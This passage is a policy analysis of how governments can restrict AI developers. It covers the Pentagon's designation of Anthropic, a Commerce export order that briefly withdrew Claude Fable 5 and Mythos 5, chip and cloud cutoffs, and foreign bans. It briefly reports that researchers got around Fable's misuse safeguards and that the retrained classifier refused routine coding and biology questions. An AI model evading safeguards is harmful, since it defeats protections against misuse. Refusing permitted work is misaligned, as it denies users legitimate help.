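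The growth rates in the November filing imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the full ban would have cost Anthropic about 9 percent of that revenue. This would have hurt the company, but it would have survived. The forecast might be too low if cloud providers had felt obliged to stop serving Anthropic. On the other hand, Anthropic had an incentive to forecast a large loss.

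Some of the damage to Anthropic's reputation was visible within weeks. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about doing business with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work is unrelated to defense. Trade associations told the court that contractors were ending contracts and rebuilding products that used Claude, so other companies suffered too.

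The government later reduced the uncertainty when its lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Even so, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may give up more than the law requires, because it risks its own government business if it misreads the rules.

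Anthropic also had to warn investors about the dispute in its S-1, the prospectus required to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections. Anthropic also said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the President's order and the designation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Companies list every serious risk in such documents, partly to avoid lawsuits, so these warnings do not show that the losses happened.

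The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the designation had done no real harm to its reputation. Lin gave this little weight because most of the measures were on hold while the company was growing. But the exclusion under the 2018 law was in force throughout because the appeals court had refused to suspend it. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year that included more than six months of that exclusion. Revenue might have grown even faster without it, but an exclusion limited to the Pentagon evidently did not cripple the company.

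### Why the Pentagon kept negotiating

Officials wanted Anthropic's product even as they excluded the company. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". His threats to use the Defense Production Act and to designate Anthropic conflicted, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too dangerous to keep. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

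More of the government became interested after Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on April 7. White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court at the same time.

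Lin took all this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quoted her on the point. More charitably, the Pentagon might have thought Claude was excellent but Anthropic's terms were unacceptable, and used the designation to get better terms. But officials who use a designation this way have a reason to withdraw it as soon as they get a deal, whatever they have said about security.

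The Pentagon acted against Anthropic despite depending on it, whereas similar dependence might have protected an aircraft manufacturer. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Replacing Claude was still slow, so the removal order allowed 180 days. The military was fighting a war and could not stop using Claude immediately, and the government demanded that Anthropic keep supplying it in the meantime.

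The government's dependence on an AI developer can also change faster than its dependence on a maker of jets or rockets. In February, several companies could offer models close to Claude. By April, Anthropic had a model for finding and fixing security flaws that officials badly wanted. An agency that excludes a developer when its models are easy to replace may want it back a few months later, and the developer can wait if private customers bring in enough revenue.

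### Could exclusion punish unsafe development?

The Anthropic case is poor evidence about how exclusion would deter safety violations. A rival watching it would learn that a developer risks its government business by limiting what officials can do with its models, but would not learn that carelessness is punished. If anything, the case gives developers a reason to accept looser terms than they think safe.

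Ordinary debarment would suit a genuine violation better, and it would not require officials to call the developer an adversary. If a court convicted a developer of lying to federal testers about a dangerous model, an agency would have clear grounds to question the developer's present responsibility. The developer would get notice and a chance to respond, and could regain its contracts by replacing the managers responsible and opening its testing to outsiders, much as BP did.

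But this would mostly protect the government from a bad supplier. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could lose a $200 million agreement with little financial harm and keep selling the dangerous model to everyone else. To hurt such a company through procurement, the government would have to make private firms choose between the developer and the Pentagon, which Hegseth tried to do without legal authority.

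## What happened when the US government took a frontier model off the market?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards and promised officials earlier access to future models. The order was the first known case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

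Officials presented the order as a way to prevent harm and did not say Anthropic had broken a rule. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can stop a model than of how it would punish a developer.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

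Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of those safeguards and reported it to the White House, according to media reports cited by Fortune (2026). The administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, an official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and it took effect immediately. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Miami Herald. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported soon after midnight that both models were off, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

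### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans too

The order required a license before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company can usually guess which country a user is in from their internet connection, but the connection doesn't reveal their citizenship.

Many people also used the models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig warned business customers that a foreign employee might reach Fable through a coding tool or an automated system that sent requests to it. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of people who were not its customers.

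Anthropic had no reliable way to verify customers' citizenship in real time, so it shut out everyone. With a few months' notice, it might have been able to verify some customers and keep serving them. The order amounted to a full withdrawal partly because it took effect immediately. Transformer argues that officials knew this and wanted Americans to lose access too. That fits the request to pause the release, which would have affected everyone.

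The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, previously its most capable model on general sale. The company's American employees could also still use Fable and Mythos internally, so a government worried about what a developer might do with a model in private would have needed a different power.

### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security.

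The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

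The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence agencies. But it found no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreigner in every country, regardless of the risk they posed.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets back an answer, while the weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud provider. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had not treated remote use of software as an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

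The best argument for the government involves distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign company could copy much of Fable this way, giving it access would be a bit like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US expressly exclude finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from a program to its source code. Also, the reported concern was that people would use Fable to attack computers, not that they would copy it.

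On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority and evidence. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) also asked whether Commerce had followed the law's process for consulting other agencies and the public before controlling an emerging technology. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

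Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what Congress had authorized. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the argument.

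Even a strong lawsuit against the export controls on Fable might have come too late to help, because the controls lasted only 18 days. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin acted quickly, but her temporary block still came 27 days after the President's order. A government can rely on weak legal authority for a short suspension, because the developer will usually get its model back sooner by negotiating than by suing.

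### How dangerous was Fable?

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use the hacking abilities it shared with Mythos. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. The government did not publish its technical evidence.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said it knew of no method that would unlock Fable's hacking abilities in general, and that probably no developer could make a model impossible to misuse. Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release anything if the government recalled every model with a flaw this small. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

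Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests of other models on the problems in Amazon's report. Several models less capable than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

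If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this information from attackers, who could get it from models still on sale. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the tests covered only the examples Amazon had found. Officials may reasonably have worried that someone would find a more serious weakness before the government had patched its systems. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find one eventually.

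The government may also have had a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only three months earlier, and Transformer could not tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Still, the security concern seems to have been at least partly genuine. Officials asked for a voluntary pause before issuing the order, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to hold back one of its models.

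### How Anthropic got the models back

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of trusted partners. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered foreigners who worked for those partners or for Anthropic. The government could vet a short list of organizations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

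In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and noted that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and on releases of the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable began returning to customers the next day.

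Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Requests to Fable that the classifier blocks go to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, a small flaw in otherwise good safeguards led to the recall.

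The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, including routine programming work. Days after Fable's return, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The newsletter's publisher, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend staff to help with the testing, quickly report serious weaknesses, and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a weakness is. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding justified a recall.

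These promises probably matter more than the classifier. A narrow technical problem let the government gain a say in how Anthropic releases future models.

### What the order cost

There is no published figure for Anthropic's lost sales, but its revenue gives an upper limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the quarter before. That implies about $11.6 billion for April to June, or $2.3 billion for an average 18 days. The order could not have cost more than that in direct sales even if it had closed the whole company. The real loss was probably a small fraction of that, since customers could still buy every other Claude model and Fable had been on sale for only three days.

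Losing customers' trust could have cost Anthropic more over time. Four days after the order, Fortune suggested that foreign buyers might move toward models from their own countries, but there's little evidence so far that many did. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to other causes, such as unpopular rules on how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker at that time of year.

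The order came as Anthropic was preparing to go public. A contract that traders used to bet on the company's value fell 3.7 percent, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*, though prices in such markets are not very reliable. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimated chance of Anthropic going public by late May 2027 from 88 to 78 percent. It expected a delay mainly because regulators would want to examine how Anthropic disclosed the order.

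Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, less than four months after the controls ended. In it, the company warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard. It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

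The order also forced businesses that had built Fable into their products to switch models over a weekend, and allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks. The order was meant to protect computer systems, but it weakened some of their defenders for two weeks or more.

All of these harms would have grown with time. By September customers would have built much more on Fable, and rivals would have had newer models on sale. The officials who issued the order expected it to last only weeks, and they were already making exceptions after two weeks. The case shows that the US government can and will take a leading model off the market within hours, but it is weak evidence that the government would keep one off for months, as the NRC did with Peach Bottom, and no evidence that it would close a whole company.

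### Does the US now license AI models?

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

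The executive order also said that nothing in its section on AI models should be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from using that section to create a license. Commerce relied on export law for the June 12 order, so the order did not strictly contradict the promise, though critics say it did. Developers who had taken the promise as a sign of the government's intentions still had reason to feel misled.

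OpenAI's next release gives the critics better evidence. On June 26, at the government's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements and argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was already working with the government on the new framework. Still, it delayed a launch it wanted, and the order against Anthropic must have made refusal look riskier.

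The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that is usually critical of Trump, concludes that the executive order, the export controls, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI also calls the June actions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and asks for clear rules on when the government may restrict a model. Bullock had described the result in similar terms.

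A developer now needs the government's cooperation to release a model that worries officials. The government took Anthropic's model off the market after the company refused a request. OpenAI agreed to a request and waited for approval to release GPT-5.6. That approval looks a lot like a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition.

But a license also protects its holder, who knows what standard to meet and normally gets notice and a chance to comply before losing the license. Anthropic had none of this protection. It let the government test Fable before the launch, released the model without anyone stopping it, and had to withdraw it three days later over an unpublished standard. The arrangement is therefore closer to a veto that officials can use when they choose. Developers have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but they still don't know how safe a model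 has to be.

The evidence is also limited to two companies and one summer. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, an upgraded version, to the general public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). As long as the August framework stays secret, other developers cannot tell whether Anthropic needed the government's approval for that release.

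## Can cutting off chips and cloud computing stop a developer?

A government can stop a developer within days if the developer rents its computing power. A developer that owns its chips can keep going for years, though it will fall behind rivals that can buy new ones. In 2018 the US cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE from its American parts, and ZTE halted its main operations in 24 days. President Trump then had the order reversed. Huawei, a larger Chinese company, survived a much longer cutoff by finding substitutes. No current US law clearly lets the government cut off an American developer in this way.

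### Why governments can deny these inputs

Few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines TSMC needs to print very fine circuits. Google designs its own AI chips but also relies on TSMC. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the world's cloud computing market. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls this supply chain "a chokepoint governments can actually grip".

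The US can control many chips that never enter the country. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need a US license to ship a chip to China. But the US depends on allies, because TSMC and ASML answer first to their own governments.

### Owning chips and renting them

A ban on selling chips to a developer reduces its supply of new chips, but the chips it already controls keep working. Suppose three developers each use 100,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model in three months, and the computing needed for a frontier model doubles every year. The first developer faces no sanctions and doubles its computing every year. A government cuts off the other two. The second developer owns all its chips, and 5 percent of them fail each year and cannot be replaced. The third rents all its chips.

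| Time since the cutoff | Unsanctioned rival's chips | Owner's chips | Renter's chips | Time the owner needs to train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3 months |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 95,000 | 0 | About 6 months |
| 2 years | 400,000 | About 90,000 | 0 | About 13 months |

The renter has no computing from the first day. The owner drops to half of its rival's computing after about 11 months. Most real developers would fall between the two. A developer that owned 30,000 chips and rented 70,000 would start with 30 percent of its rival's computing, a level the owner would not fall to for about 19 months.

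The example probably makes the cutoff look more effective than it would be, because it ignores smuggling, chips from other suppliers and better training methods. A developer that saw the ban coming could also stockpile chips. But the developer would have to use some of its chips to serve customers, which would slow its training further.

Cutting off new chips does very little to remove a dangerous model from service. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a developer that owns its chips could keep the model running after the cutoff. Google is in much the same position because it has its own chips and data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing and would be easier to stop.

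### ZTE in 2018

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally supplying American technology to Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department suspended $300 million of this, along with a seven-year denial order, on condition that ZTE kept its promises. ZTE told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses.

On April 15, 2018, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the denial order into effect. BIS found that ZTE had made false statements during and after the settlement talks, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Imposes Strict Export Denial Order On ZTE*. Because the order was already part of the settlement, BIS could act without bringing a new case over the original exports.

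American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to JD Supra. The order stopped them from selling ZTE even off-the-shelf parts and software, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). On May 9 ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. ZTE still bought most of its components elsewhere, but a phone or network switch cannot work with a quarter of its parts missing.

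Four days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that China had lost too many jobs. The two countries were in trade talks at the time. In June the Commerce Department announced a new settlement, under which ZTE would pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior management. For ten years, ZTE would also host a compliance team that BIS selected and that answered to BIS, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018).

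The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version. BIS ended the denial order on July 13, according to Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm. The order had lasted 89 days. ZTE lost about $1 billion that year and was profitable again the next year.

ZTE is the best evidence that a cutoff can stop a large company, and it shows that a cutoff can also force a company to change. The 2017 fine left ZTE's managers in place and evidently did not persuade them to be honest with officials. The denial order forced them out within three months. However, Trump gave up the sanction for reasons unrelated to ZTE's conduct. Other companies could reasonably conclude that their punishment would depend partly on their government's relations with his.

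The second settlement gave officials more options if ZTE broke its promises again. They could seize the $400 million or activate a new suspended denial order, this one for ten years. An AI regulator could copy this by making a developer that had broken the rules put a large sum in escrow. Officials might be willing to seize that money even if they were afraid to cut off the developer's computing.

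### Huawei after 2019

The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, accusing it of violating sanctions on Iran. The listing was looser than ZTE's denial order, because the Commerce Department could license sales to Huawei and often did. TSMC could also keep making chips that Huawei designed, until the department extended its rules to cover them in 2020. TSMC's deliveries stopped that September, 16 months after the listing, and Huawei had used the time to stockpile.

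Huawei's revenue kept growing in 2019 and 2020, then fell by 29 percent in 2021. It could no longer get enough advanced chips for its phones, and it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. China supported Huawei through subsidies and equipment purchases by state-owned phone networks. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan (about $118 billion), close to its 2020 peak of 891 billion.

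Huawei had several advantages over ZTE. It was much larger, it designed many of its own chips, and the US cut it off gradually. Both Huawei and the Chinese government had also seen what happened to ZTE. Huawei lost most of its phone business outside China because of the sanctions, and its chips are still harder to make in quantity than Nvidia's. But the sanctions also gave Huawei and the Chinese government a strong reason to build a domestic supply chain. Huawei now sells AI chips to other Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best ones, so the sanctions on Huawei have made later sanctions on others less effective.

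### Chinese AI developers on the Entity List

The US has put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, though never for unsafe development. In October 2019 it added SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, and iFlytek, a speech recognition specialist. It accused them of helping repress Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, which both companies denied. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a developer of large language models, for supporting China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not affect its business much.

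None of the three had to close. SenseTime sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in December 2021, raising about $740 million. A separate US Treasury ban on Americans investing in the company had briefly delayed the sale. iFlytek turned to Huawei's chips to train its models, and its revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Zhipu kept releasing strong models after the US added it to the Entity List, and it raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

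These cases are weaker evidence than they seem of how badly a cutoff can hurt an AI developer. In 2019 SenseTime and iFlytek needed far fewer chips than a frontier developer does now. The US listed Zhipu more than two years after banning sales of the most advanced AI chips to every company in China, so the listing took away little that Zhipu could still legally buy. The companies could also keep renting computing power, which US export law did not generally restrict. A developer that could not legally buy chips or rent computing power anywhere would be in much more trouble.

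### Nvidia's chips for China

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a license for certain chips, effective immediately. BIS later used the same kind of order against Anthropic's models. In October 2022 BIS issued broader rules, and Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to stay just within them. A year later BIS banned the modified versions too. The Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warning that if companies redesigned a chip around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

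Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration began requiring a license for it in April 2025, which cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion in unsold inventory and related charges. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the chip in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

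In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviewed each license application individually instead of presuming that it would deny it. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that there were enough chips for American buyers, and independent testers in the US had to examine the chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the US on their way to China.

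BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

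*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200 chips, but required most of the chips each company could buy under its US license to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it was no longer shipping them.

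A sanction can deter a developer only if the developer knows what conduct will trigger it. Chinese developers could not have learned this from the US export rules on H20 and H200 chips, because those rules depended on trade talks, lobbying and tariff revenue, not on what developers did about safety. China's own import limits also weaken any future threat, because the US cannot do much harm by withholding chips that the Chinese government already stops developers from buying.

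### Rented computing

Private cloud companies can cut off a customer quickly. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting the site because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler was offline by early on January 11 and took about five weeks to return with a new host. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued.

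Neither company was training large AI models. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which many firms rent out, and it was still offline for more than a month. A frontier developer would have to find tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place, and the few companies that have them might be under the same order.

Until late 2026, US export law let most foreign customers rent chips that they could not buy, because BIS did not count selling computing power over the internet as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore legally use Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data center. In May 2026, BIS told exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China (BIS, 2026). But it let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already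 had, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026).

BIS went further with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes far more chips than that, so the rule should cover any serious attempt to train one.

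The rule regulates the chips, not their rental, so BIS did not have to declare renting a form of export. Data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off the chips in a Malaysian data center, but it can threaten the owner's supply of new ones. Most owners would presumably give up a Chinese customer to keep Nvidia as a supplier.

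Congress may give BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

### Could the US cut off an American developer?

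Congress wrote export law to control what leaves the country and who abroad receives it, so the Entity List is no use against an American developer. A denial order can name an American company, but it covers exports, so that company could keep buying chips for its data centers in Texas. The November rule covers computing for companies based in embargoed countries, and the Remote Access Security Act would cover only foreign users. The June order against Anthropic's models did not cover the company's chips.

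The Institute for Law & AI's memo, from about 2024, covers other powers that might work. The strongest candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety requirements, or order the remaining developers to prioritize other work. The memo describes this as unlikely and "unprecedentedly aggressive", because no President has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress also has to renew the act periodically, so a regulator could not count on it indefinitely.

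The President's emergency economic powers are a worse fit. They apply to transactions that involve a foreign country or national, and the emergency must come largely from abroad. A lawyer might argue that buying chips made in Taiwan is such a transaction, but it would be hard to describe an American company's violation of safety rules as a foreign emergency. The memo also discusses a 1934 communications law that might let the President close data centers in a war or national emergency. No President has used it this way, and according to the memo, courts probably wouldn't allow it.

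Government contracts might offer an easier route. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services to federal agencies. According to the memo, the government could make its contractors promise not to deal with developers that break safety rules, and this requirement would probably survive in court. Hegseth's threat to the Pentagon's contractors had a similar aim but no legal basis. Even a lawful rule would depend on cloud companies valuing their federal business above their largest AI customers, and some of these companies own shares in those customers.

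New legislation would be more reliable. Just Security's essay proposes that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a serious risk assessment. ControlAI's compute licenses and the scheme Smith described would have much the same effect.

### What a cutoff would do to suppliers

A cutoff also hurts the companies that planned to sell to the developer. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in fiscal 2025. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centers. If the government banned Oracle from serving OpenAI, the law would probably excuse it from the contract, but it would still owe its lenders and landlords.

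Oracle's losses would depend on how quickly it found other customers. While chips are scarce, OpenAI's rivals might take over much of the capacity within months. Nvidia's experience partly supports this. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Kress expected no harm to total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for Nvidia's newer chips. If demand for AI fell, Oracle would find it much harder to replace OpenAI, and its lenders would have good reason to lobby against the ban.

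The government could reduce these losses by freezing a developer's computing at its current level. The developer could keep using the chips it had but could not add any, much as Wells Fargo could keep its assets but not grow. Cloud companies would keep the income from existing data centers, and customers would keep their service. In the example above, a frozen developer would have half of its rival's computing after one year and a quarter after two, whether it owned its chips or rented them.

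A freeze would disrupt contracts for unfinished data centers, so it would still affect Oracle, but Oracle would have time to look for other tenants before the buildings were ready. The government would also need to count the developer's chips, including any it rented abroad or through another company.

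## Can foreign markets punish a developer its own government protects?

Foreign governments can sometimes make a protected developer change a product. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 after Italy acted against it, and Elon Musk's xAI restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026 after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to ask developers to withdraw models from its market, but so far it has only asked them for information. None of these governments could stop a foreign developer from training its next model.

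### When a foreign ban would hurt

If France closed its market to an American developer, most of the lost jobs and tax revenue would be in the US, so French officials would have less reason than American ones to hold back. But the threat of closure works only if the developer would lose more by leaving the market than by complying, and if the country can do without the product.

Developers take large markets seriously. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

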